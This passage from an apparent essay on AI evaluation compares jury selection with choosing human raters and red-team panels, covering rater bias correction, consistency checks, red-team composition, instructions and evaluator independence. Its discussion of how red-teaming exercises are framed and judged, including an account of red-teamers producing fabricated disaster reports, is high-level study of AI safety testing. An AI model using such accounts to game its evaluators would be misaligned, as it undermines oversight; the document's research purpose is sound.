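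People who work in Arizona's courts disagree about the change. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 of them for *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*. Judges tended to support the change, largely because they thought it made selection more efficient. Trial lawyers complained that they had lost control over who sat on the jury and thought trials had become less fair.

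### Excluding opponents of the death penalty

Judges can also skew a jury by removing jurors for cause, even when they have a good reason for each removal. In most American death-penalty cases, the same jury decides whether the defendant is guilty and then whether he should be executed. Before the trial, in a process called death qualification, the judge removes anyone whose opposition to capital punishment would prevent them from considering a death sentence as the law requires.

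The removals make sense for the sentencing decision, since a juror who would never vote for death can't apply a law that allows it. But people's views on execution are related to their views on the rest of criminal justice. Diamond and Hans cite surveys in which Black Americans were more opposed to the death penalty and more doubtful that the police are fair. Removing opponents of execution therefore also changes who decides whether the defendant is guilty.

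Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Phoebe Ellsworth tested the effect of death qualification in a 1984 experiment. They showed a video of a murder trial to 288 adults who were eligible for jury service and had said they could judge guilt fairly. Before any discussion, about 78% of those who would have passed death qualification voted guilty, compared with about 53% of those who would have been excluded. The second group had only 30 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 25 percentage points.

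The Supreme Court considered this and similar research in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). The majority criticised the studies but assumed, for the sake of argument, that death qualification makes juries somewhat more likely to convict. The Court still upheld the practice, by six votes to three. It reasoned that a jury is impartial if each member can conscientiously apply the law, and that the Constitution doesn't require a balance of viewpoints.

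That standard, whatever its merits as law, is a poor one for choosing raters. Every member of a death-qualified jury may be conscientious, yet the jury may convict people whom a more representative one would acquit, because the screening has given its members a shared bias.

A developer could easily bias a rater pool by accident. Suppose it wants to know which of two chatbot answers about medication is clearer, and drops raters who believe chatbots should never discuss medication, because they would reject both. The exclusion is reasonable for this task, but if the developer then asks the remaining raters whether the chatbot's financial advice is too risky, it has already removed many of the people most likely to say yes. Courts have been reluctant to seat separate juries for guilt and sentencing, partly because of the cost of hearing the evidence twice. A developer can recruit a new pool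 for the second question much more cheaply. It should apply the exclusion only to the task that requires it.

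## Should a biased rater be excluded, or measured and corrected?

If a biased rater knows her subject and the developer can measure her bias, correcting her ratings usually loses less information than excluding her. Exclusion makes sense for raters who answer at random, or who know nothing that a neutral person doesn't. A judge has to keep or dismiss a prospective juror after seeing her for a few minutes, but a developer can watch a rater make hundreds of judgments before deciding. The developer can show her the same item twice, compare her choices with other people's, and give her some topics but not others. It can also keep her ratings and adjust them, which a court can't do with a juror's vote.

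### What a screen removes

Suppose 20 of 100 raters are biased, and a questionnaire correctly classifies 70% of the biased raters and 70% of the sound ones. Professional consultants predicted mock jurors' votes with about that accuracy. The questionnaire would remove 14 biased raters and 24 sound ones. The table compares this with a screen that is 82% accurate, like the best algorithm in the same test. The figures are illustrative because the number of biased raters is assumed and predicting a juror's vote differs from finding a biased rater.

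| Screen | Biased raters removed (of 20) | Sound raters removed (of 80) | Biased share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 70% correct | 14 | 24 | 9.7% |
| 82% correct | 16.4 | 14.4 | 5.2% |

When bias is rarer, screening removes more sound raters for each biased one. If only five of the 100 raters were biased, the 70% screen would remove about eight sound raters for every biased one.

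A screen does even more harm if it mistakes experts for biased raters, which may happen if it asks about strong opinions or industry ties. Suppose 20 of the 80 sound raters are experts. On a hard question, the experts' average error is zero, the 60 sound laypeople share an error of 0.4, and the biased raters err by 0.5 in the same direction. The pool's average is then off by 0.34. If the 70% screen removes experts and laypeople at the same rate, the error falls slightly, to 0.32. If 16 of the 24 sound raters it removes are experts, the error rises to 0.38, even though the share of biased raters falls by about half.

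Watching raters work detects bias much more accurately than a questionnaire does. Suppose the developer gives each rater 100 pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair favouring a particular drug company. An unbiased rater picks the answer favouring the company half the time, and a biased one 70% of the time. If the developer flags everyone who picks it at least 60 times, it will catch about 99% of the biased raters and wrongly flag about 3% of the unbiased ones. With only ten pairs and a cutoff of six, it would miss 15% of the biased raters and wrongly flag 38% of the unbiased ones.

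### Removing inconsistent raters

A simpler check is to repeat some of a rater's earlier items and see whether she gives the same answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

Their main result, from the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, is that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. To test the effect on labels, they split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took each panel's majority verdict.

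Both figures seem to overstate the effect. In the detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 (7%) changed when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two. Some borderline prompts would also change label between any two groups of raters. Still, changing the label on one prompt in nine is a large effect for what looks like routine cleaning.

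The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied among different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied overall. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 therefore counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes a mild privacy request from a dangerous one, although the second may be the better rater. They say that nobody yet knows whether filtering on this measure improves a reward model. They also found no clear division between good and bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire.

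Even a good consistency check can't detect a steady bias. If an answer deserves the score T, a rater with bias b scores it T + b + e the first time and T + b + e′ the second, where e and e′ are noise. The difference between the two scores is e − e′, which doesn't include b. A developer that relies on this check may drop undecided raters and keep those with the firmest convictions.

### Adding a leaning to the choice model

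To correct a leaning, the developer has to separate it from the quality of the answers. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and d is the gap in quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for the rater:

d = (quality of A − quality of B) + θ × (slant of A − slant of B)

Here θ is the rater's leaning. The slant is 1 if a response has some attribute, such as recommending a brand-name drug, and 0 if it doesn't.

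Suppose A recommends the brand, B recommends the generic, and B is better by 1. A neutral rater picks A 27% of the time. A rater with a leaning of 1.5 towards the brand has d = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so she picks A 62% of the time. If both responses recommend the brand, her leaning doesn't affect d, and her choice is as informative as anyone else's.

Uniform leniency also cancels out when comparing answers scored by the same rater, though it still distorts absolute scores. If the developer assigned items to raters at random, it can correct absolute scores by subtracting each rater's average from her scores. Without random assignment, a rater who happened to get the best answers would look lenient.

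To correct for bias, the developer needs to know who made each judgment and which responses had the attribute. The developer can start by assuming that no rater leans toward or away from the attribute, and estimate each response's quality from the votes. It then holds those scores fixed and estimates each rater's leaning from the comparisons in which only one response had the attribute. It re-estimates quality with those leanings included, repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize, and trains on the quality scores alone. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the leanings while training the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

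This correction keeps the biased rater's votes but changes how much the model learns from each one. At the start of training, an ordinary vote has a weight of 0.5. If a rater has a leaning of 1.5 toward the brand, her vote has a weight of 0.18 when she picks the brand and 0.82 when she picks the generic. Her vote therefore counts about 4.5 times as much when it goes against her leaning as when it follows it. That seems right, because a company employee who prefers the answer recommending a rival's product probably has a good reason.

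### What votes can't reveal

If two raters lean towards the brand by 0.5 and 1.5, and the brand answer is worse than the generic answer by 1, their values of d are −0.5 and 0.5. They would have the same values if the answers were equally good and the raters leaned by −0.5 and 0.5. The raters would vote the same way in both cases, so the developer can't tell from any number of votes whether both raters favour the brand or they lean in opposite directions.

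Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any number of raters, votes show how far each rater leans compared with the others but not how far they lean on average. Recruiting people who lean the other way therefore isn't enough to reveal a shared leaning, because the votes show how far apart the two camps are but not where the neutral point lies between them. The developer needs an outside reference, such as gold items, raters it has good reason to think are neutral, or opposing raters whose leanings it already knows.

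The proof also requires any two raters to be linked, directly or through other raters, by shared comparisons in which only one response had the attribute. OpenAI gave most InstructGPT comparisons to only one contractor each, which would leave few such links.

Without an outside reference, the developer has to decide how much of the attribute it wants. In Ferrara and colleagues' default setting, the model shows the attribute about as often as it did before preference training. The developer can set a different target, such as recommending brands and generics equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, which the developer can't derive from the labels.

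Developers may suspect that their raters fall into several types without knowing what those types are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise votes alone can't identify these hidden types, and that developers need rankings of three or more responses. Developers would have such data if they collected rankings, as OpenAI did, and stored them whole instead of only as pairs.

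### How well correction works

Ferrara and colleagues first tested their method on 60 simulated raters, whose leanings they knew. The researchers ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man and a Black or a white person. The raters had an average leaning of about 1 towards women's names and towards Black names. Before training, the models signed with each kind of name about half the time. Ordinary training on the raters' votes raised the rate for the favoured names to 96–99%. The corrected method removed 81–95% of that shift, with no loss of quality according to an AI judge.

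This test favoured the method, because the simulated raters voted according to the same equation the method uses. Even so, it showed that opposing raters can make a bias harder to remove as well as harder to see. All three groups favoured women's names, but one group leaned against Black names. Its votes partly cancelled the others', so the method underestimated the average leaning (at most 0.68, when the true figure was 1.13) and left some of it in the model.

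Estimating a single leaning for the whole pool produced almost the same model as estimating one for each rater. This is useful for public datasets, which often don't identify raters. But the individual estimates correlated with the true leanings at 0.95 and 0.98, so a developer could use them to find raters who need a closer look.

The test on real people used 30,847 judgments by 227 raters, who tended to favour longer answers. Ordinary training made the smaller of two models write answers about a third longer, and the correction removed roughly half of the increase. Removing only half may be right, since longer answers are sometimes better. After ordinary training, the model predicted raters' choices considerably better when the two answers differed in length, a sign that it had learned to rely on length. The correction nearly eliminated this gap in prediction. An older method designed only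 for length removed more of the increase, but the resulting model favoured shorter answers.

A computer can easily measure an answer's length, but correcting for a rater's stake in a drug company requires someone to decide which answers favour the company, and that person may be biased too. The method also corrects only for attributes the developer names, so the effects of any others stay in the model. It treats each leaning as constant, whereas Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work could shift raters' preferences over time. If they are right, a developer would have to keep measuring them.

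### Estimating reliability from agreement

An older approach doesn't require the developer to name an attribute. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates on patient records when nobody knows the true answers.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two steps. The first uses an initial guess at each rater's error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for every item. The second uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates. The steps repeat until the results settle. Each rater has separate error rates for each true answer, so the method can detect a rater who misses many harmful replies but rarely flags a harmless one.

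Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time call a reply safe, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it unsafe. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the odds that this reply is unsafe are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8 to 1, so the method labels it unsafe despite the majority vote.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters of mixed quality, with three labels per item. When raters' errors depended on the true answer, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

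The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose eight of ten raters wrongly believe that a baby with a cold should wait to be vaccinated. They agree with one another on every question about colds and vaccines, so the method will rate them as reliable and the two nurses who contradict them as unreliable, and will give the nurses' votes less weight.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods of this kind can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If three independent reviewers approve the label, the chance that it's right rises to 96%. But if the reviewers share a bias that would make them approve this label 90% of the time even if it were wrong, the chance stays at 50%, however many of them approve it. Yang and colleagues'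 system allows for both possibilities, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias, and can request a new label or send the item to an arbitrator. In their experiments, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of about 5% compared with a system that tracked correctness and bias separately.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in AI judges. Nine models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth

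9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. Human raters did better on the same kind of task, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but their errors weren't independent either.

### Choosing whose judgments count

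These methods try to recover one right answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the developer decide whose answer to use when groups disagree. Its model learned from about 17,000 people's toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments to predict how each person would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the jury's makeup, such as six men and six women. The system draws many juries that match, predicts every member's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

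Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries included 2.9 times as many non-white people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the dataset's implicit jury, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

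An error of 0.62 is large when many comments fall near the boundary between toxic and harmless. Xu and colleagues later compared jury learning with several other methods, including one of their own, on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity ratings, apparently the same ones Gordon and colleagues used. Only 40% of the raters in that comparison appeared in both the training and test data, so the model often had to predict ratings from people it had not been trained on.

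Jury learning gives a developer an alternative to dismissing raters. A developer that had recorded raters' views on vaccines could leave sceptics off the predicted jury for questions about vaccines and include them for everything else. But the developer chooses the jury, and no opposing side can object to its choices. A jury of predicted votes is also, in Coyne's terms, evidence of what people think rather than a panel with authority, because none of its members has considered the case.

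### Mirrored items, recusal and balanced panels

A developer can measure a leaning more directly with mirrored items. Each item has two versions that differ only in which side the better answer favours. In one version, a clear answer recommends company X's allergy tablet and a muddled one recommends company Y's. The other version swaps the names. If the clear answer is better by q and a rater leans towards X by θ, the formula gives d = q + θ for the first version and d = q − θ for the second.

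Suppose she picks the clear answer 92% of the time when it recommends X and 62% of the time when it recommends Y. Those rates correspond to d = 2.5 and d = 0.5. Her leaning is half the difference between these values, 1, and the quality gap is their average, 1.5. Mirrored items provide a neutral point, which ordinary votes can't, because the developer has built both versions to have the same quality gap. The method therefore works even if every rater favours X.

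One test of this approach on people, Haverals's experiment with swapped author labels, found that participants preferred passages labelled as human-written. But some questions can't be mirrored. A developer can't swap "vaccinate now" with "wait" and keep the medical facts the same, so it needs gold items to detect a leaning about vaccines. Raters may also notice a mirrored pair and try to look consistent. To reduce this risk, the developer can keep the two versions well apart or show them to different raters, though using different raters measures only the group's leaning, not each person's.

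Topic-level recusal keeps a rater in the pool but takes her off subjects on which she has a stake or a strong leaning, so a screen's mistakes do much less harm. The 70% screen removed 38 of 100 raters. If vaccine questions make up 5% of the work, taking those 38 people off vaccine questions reduces the pool's capacity by less than 2%, compared with 38% if the developer dismisses them. The benefit is smaller if the wrongly recused raters are vaccine experts, because the developer loses them on the questions where it needed them. Recusal may also make little difference to the result, as one analysis of FDA committees suggested.

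Recusing raters who have a stake in the outcome depends on their disclosing it. A developer that wants to keep its name from raters could still ask about their ties to each company on a list. Disclosure helps the developer identify which ratings to check for bias, though it doesn't make them less biased. For example, Ferrara and colleagues' model can estimate a bias shared by a known class of raters, which could be everyone with ties to one manufacturer.

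Balancing a panel requires less information about individual raters than correcting each one, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of bias. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, so neutral raters would prefer it 62% of the time. Half the panel leans towards A by 2 and half leans towards B by 2. The first half prefers A 92% of the time and the second half 18%, which averages 55%. A reward model trained on these votes would still favor A, but it would put the quality gap at about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Correcting for each rater's leaning would recover the full gap. If one side leans by 2 and the other by only 1, equal numbers of raters won't even balance the panel.

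Sana and colleagues' lottery is only a partial test of balancing a pool, because it balanced demographic traits and not leanings. A developer that wants to balance leanings has to measure them first, and could then correct for them instead. Balance is more useful where nobody can say what a neutral answer would be, as with the morality of abortion, because the developer has no gold items or mirror image to correct against.

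Coyne proposes using experts for facts and a broader panel for values. The closest test of this proposal is the dress-code experiment, in which people reported facts differently when they knew the rule. A developer could use mirrored items to check whether its experts have the same problem. It would ask two groups of clinicians for a drug's complication rate, telling one group that a high figure will block the chatbot's reply and the other that a low figure will. If the groups give different rates, the clinicians are letting the consequences affect how they read the evidence, and the developer should stop telling them how their answers will be used.

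## Who should sit on a red-team panel?

A biased rater skews the results because her scores go into an average. A red-team panel instead lists every apparent failure that any member finds. A member who badly wants the system to fail may therefore add to the list, and the developer can check each failure she reports.

Suppose three clinicians and a campaigner against medical chatbots look for dangerous answers from the same chatbot, and find ten different faults between them.

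| Tester | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| Clinician B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0 |
| Clinician C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Campaigner | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |

Each clinician finds more faults than the campaigner and raises no false alarms. But the three clinicians together find only seven of the ten faults, because C finds nothing that A and B missed. A panel of A, B and the campaigner finds all ten, though someone has to check her five false alarms. If the panel were scoring how serious a fault is, the campaigner would be a worse choice than C. If each clinician gives a fault 4 out of 10 and she gives it 10, putting her in C's place raises the average from 4 to 6.

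Similar testers can also make a search look finished when it isn't. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a system has ten faults, and testers A and B find six each, with five in common. The same method gives an estimated total of 6 × 6 / 5, or about seven, which is how many they have already found. The estimate is too low because it assumes that every fault is equally easy for both testers to find, and clinicians with the same training may all overlook the remaining three.

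It also matters which result a tester has a stake in. A tester who wants the product to fail reports too much, but a colleague can check her reports by repeating her tests. One who wants it to pass may stop early or leave out something she found, which leaves colleagues with no report to check. This does little harm if others are searching the same area, but a lot if the developer cites her lack of findings as evidence that the product is safe.

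The campaigner also becomes a problem if the developer summarizes the panel's work only as the share of attacks that succeed. She could raise that share by repeating her one reliable attack twenty times, without finding anything new.

### Choosing, searching and judging

Red-teaming involves deciding what to test, looking for failures, and judging how serious each failure is. One person may do all three, but a stake in the results does much more damage to the choice of tests and the judgments of severity than to the search for failures.

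When people with a stake in the results influence what to test, anything they omit can limit the whole panel's work. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that the company's internal teams generally set the first priorities because they know the early test results and what the new model should be able to do. Outside testers then help to refine or widen the list. The reason for starting with internal teams is sensible, but staff also have an interest in which questions are left out.

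The problems red-teamers look for can differ greatly from those users encounter. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared samples from three red-teaming exercises, including their own at Google DeepMind, with conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, but under 1% of the red-teamers' conversations did. Some of this gap is intentional, since red-teamers look for grave harms while users also complain about everyday ones. But a panel that hardly tests ordinary advice will miss most of the failures in that advice.

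Nobody is neutral about which dangers matter most, so a developer could divide the testing time among people with different priorities and let none of them veto another's topics. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. Those groups would be natural candidates for a share of the time.

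People with strong stakes can take part in the search itself, provided the members don't all share the same stakes. A shared background is a bigger worry. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty described the work as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and two as detecting inappropriate content. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. They may be very good at searching and still overlook the prompts a nurse would try first.

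Judging severity is a form of rating, so it has the same problems as other rating. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran automated evaluators from them on identical outputs. The evaluators sometimes gave different results for the same response, enough to change conclusions about how models compare. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful, while others counted only answers that could plausibly cause harm. The developer should choose the definition before the search begins, because the broader one would benefit a critic and the narrower one would benefit the developer.

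The people who judge the finds should also be different from the people who searched for them. OpenAI usually asks red-teamers to document their finds in a set format, which often includes a risk level. The company then decides whether each find breaks its policies. The judgment is therefore left to a tester who may want her find to count and a company that may prefer it not to. Weidinger and colleagues instead gave each conversation to two annotators who hadn't taken part in it. If their ratings differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

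Even independent judges may disagree about some of the problems a panel reports. Clinicians can quickly confirm that a chatbot gave the wrong dose, but the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies often disagreed about how harmful the replies were. False alarms on questions like that take more work to check.

### How panels form

For OpenAI, the right mix of red-teamers depends on the product. Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, gender, age, location and languages as things to vary. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour when it tested GPT-4, while misinformation and bias mattered more for its image generator DALL-E 3. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that before launching GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Red-teamers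 found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which a panel testing only text couldn't have discovered.

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a standing network from which it could draw panels. Its criteria included expertise in a relevant field, diverse backgrounds, a passion for improving AI safety and "No conflicts of interest", though the announcement didn't define a conflict of interest. A passion for safety is a bias, but a useful one in people looking for flaws, so selecting for it while excluding people with conflicts of interest seems about right for a panel with that task.

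Panels on more dangerous subjects need stricter entry requirements. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited trusted specialists from a vetted list and also considered new applicants, offering $25,000 to the first person to meet the full challenge. A prize gives people a stake in finding failures, so it suits a search but would be a bad way to pay judges. It can also narrow the search. Weidinger and colleagues, who paid their own testers by the hour, point out that rewards for easily identified harms encourage testers to concentrate on those harms.

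Red-teamers inside companies can face pressure from leadership. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One outsourced red-teamer said his team had produced fabricated weather-disaster reports, which its leadership first thought might help promote the product. Later the leadership angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. At several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. This may save time, but it gives attackers a reason to find fewer problems, because they also have to fix them.

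Ren and colleagues also found that red-teamers seldom drew on research with users. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague and inconsistent answers, from teenagers to their own platform's customers. One company, however, recruited particularly aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers. These are individual accounts, so they show what can happen inside organisations but not how often it does.

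Public exercises recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose the team for a second exercise, at a cybersecurity conference, from the 30 highest scorers. A third exercise, with Singapore's government, tested for bias across nine countries and their languages.

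Choosing by score tests skill directly, unlike choosing by CV. But the 30 best scorers won't necessarily make the best panel, because they may find the same faults, just as clinician C added nothing to A and B. The organisers could have picked the top scorer first, then whoever had found the most faults that she missed, and so on. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises bring in knowledge of local norms that in-house teams lack. That is plausible, but they don't compare what the public finds with what an expert panel finds, and several of them work for Humane Intelligence.

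Another way to reduce overlap is to mix people within each team. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) describes a two-hour event at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where organisers invited 42 people and mixed degrees, career stages and specialities across four teams. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose adding policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists to technical staff, and having the team question a project's assumptions before anyone builds it. Neither source compares mixed teams with uniform ones, so the case for mixing rests mostly on the reasoning that similar people tend to find the same problems.

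### Matching testers to the people at risk

Weidinger and colleagues ran the best experiment on panel composition. In January 2024, 225 people tried, in 8,360 conversations, to make a chatbot break rules, including rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. When the instructions named a demographic group as the target, members of that group made about half of the attempts and outsiders made the rest. The researchers thought members might know the relevant slurs and stereotypes better.

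Group membership made no statistically significant difference to how often red-teamers got the chatbot to break a rule. Members got it to break the rule they had been assigned in 26% of attempts, and outsiders in 29%. Members got it to break any rule, assigned or not, in 41% of attempts, and outsiders in 35%.

Group membership affected judgment. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other annotators. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said.

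So matching seems to matter more for judges than for searchers. However, the experiment measured how often attempts succeeded, while a panel's value also depends on how many different failures it finds. Members and outsiders could have succeeded equally often but found different failures. The detailed instructions may also have given outsiders some of the knowledge that members already had.

The higher rate of complaints also doesn't prove that members judged better. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as expertise and think the affected group has the best claim to decide what offends it. That is a good argument about whether a remark offends the group, but a weaker one about whether a statistic about the group is true.

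Searching for slurs and stereotypes against their own group can also be hard on people. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people did this in 45-minute sessions. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Participants found the work demanding, and one asked to stop early. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether participants found more than others would have. Given the results in *STAR*, a developer could reasonably make this searching optional for members of the group and use more of their time for judging.

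### What the instructions do to a search

A developer also shapes a search by telling the panel what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions simply asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories.

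They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker made 100 attempts with each set against each of five models, for a total of 22,500. Another AI judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attempts that succeeded |
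|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Low / medium / high detail about the risk | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate almost as much as the model under test did. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A developer that tests two models with different instructions could therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in safety.

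The effect of greater detail varied by type of harm. For loss of autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the least detail to 15.3% with the most. For psychological harm, success fell and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail focuses the search, which helps only if the target is neither heavily guarded nor too narrow.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because these came with the five original sets of instructions, which could differ in many other ways. The larger limitation is that no people took part. An AI attacker follows its instructions literally, whereas a campaigner may ignore hers and pursue her own aims, which is one more reason to have her on the panel. But human testers may be just as suggestible as the AI. An experiment that gave panels of people different instructions would settle this, and it wouldn't be expensive.

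Vague instructions don't guarantee a broad search either. Weidinger and colleagues compared their exercise with two that gave testers more freedom. The freer testers clustered around topics such as malicious requests and personal data, and didn't cover a broader range overall. A mixed panel may therefore still need someone to assign areas, while leaving members some time to follow their own ideas.

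### Testers who depend on the developer

Most red-teamers are paid by the developer or need its permission, and often both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour the developer, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings.

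If a firm hopes for $500,000 of repeat business from a developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the report would cost the firm $100,000 of business on average. A member of OpenAI's network who works five or ten hours a year has far less money at stake. Specialist evaluation firms have the most to lose, and developers rely on them for the most technical tests.

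Access to a model can be worth more to a red-teamer than the fee. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Ahmad and colleagues add that red-teamers see models early and could gain an unfair advantage in research or business. A tester building a product on the same model would want to keep that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it. A developer can ask them to sell those shares, as it can with other raters.

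Confidentiality terms affect what the public learns about a tester's findings. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under its contract excerpts, both the assessor's own results and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI links to three outside reports published after such reviews, so the approval requirement doesn't prevent all publication. But readers can't tell what a review removed or whether other reports went unpublished.

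Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a way to get dangerous help from a model would assist people who intend harm. A developer may also fear that a hostile critic will leak what she learns. It can limit her access and agree with her in advance on how she may report her findings, rather than keep her off the panel.

Public commitments are harder to manage than financial interests. A panelist who has campaigned to halt AI development would look foolish if she declared a new model safe, as would one who has spent years dismissing fears about AI as science fiction if he found a serious danger. No experiment seems to have tested how such commitments affect red-teaming. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, leave political and ideological conflicts for further research. Until there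 is evidence, a developer can include both people in the search for dangers, have someone else also cover any area the optimist covers, and not let either be the sole judge of severity.

### What standards and laws require

Standards on independence mostly deal with money and control over reports. AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper recommends going further, with public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer.

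*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) covers evaluators who work inside a developer. At a minimum, they should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the outcome. OpenAI's 2025 terms meet the last condition, but the company's right to approve publications is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, even if it uses that right only to protect secrets and correct mistakes.

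The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen. They would separate the paying company from the evaluating organisation, for example through a shared fund.

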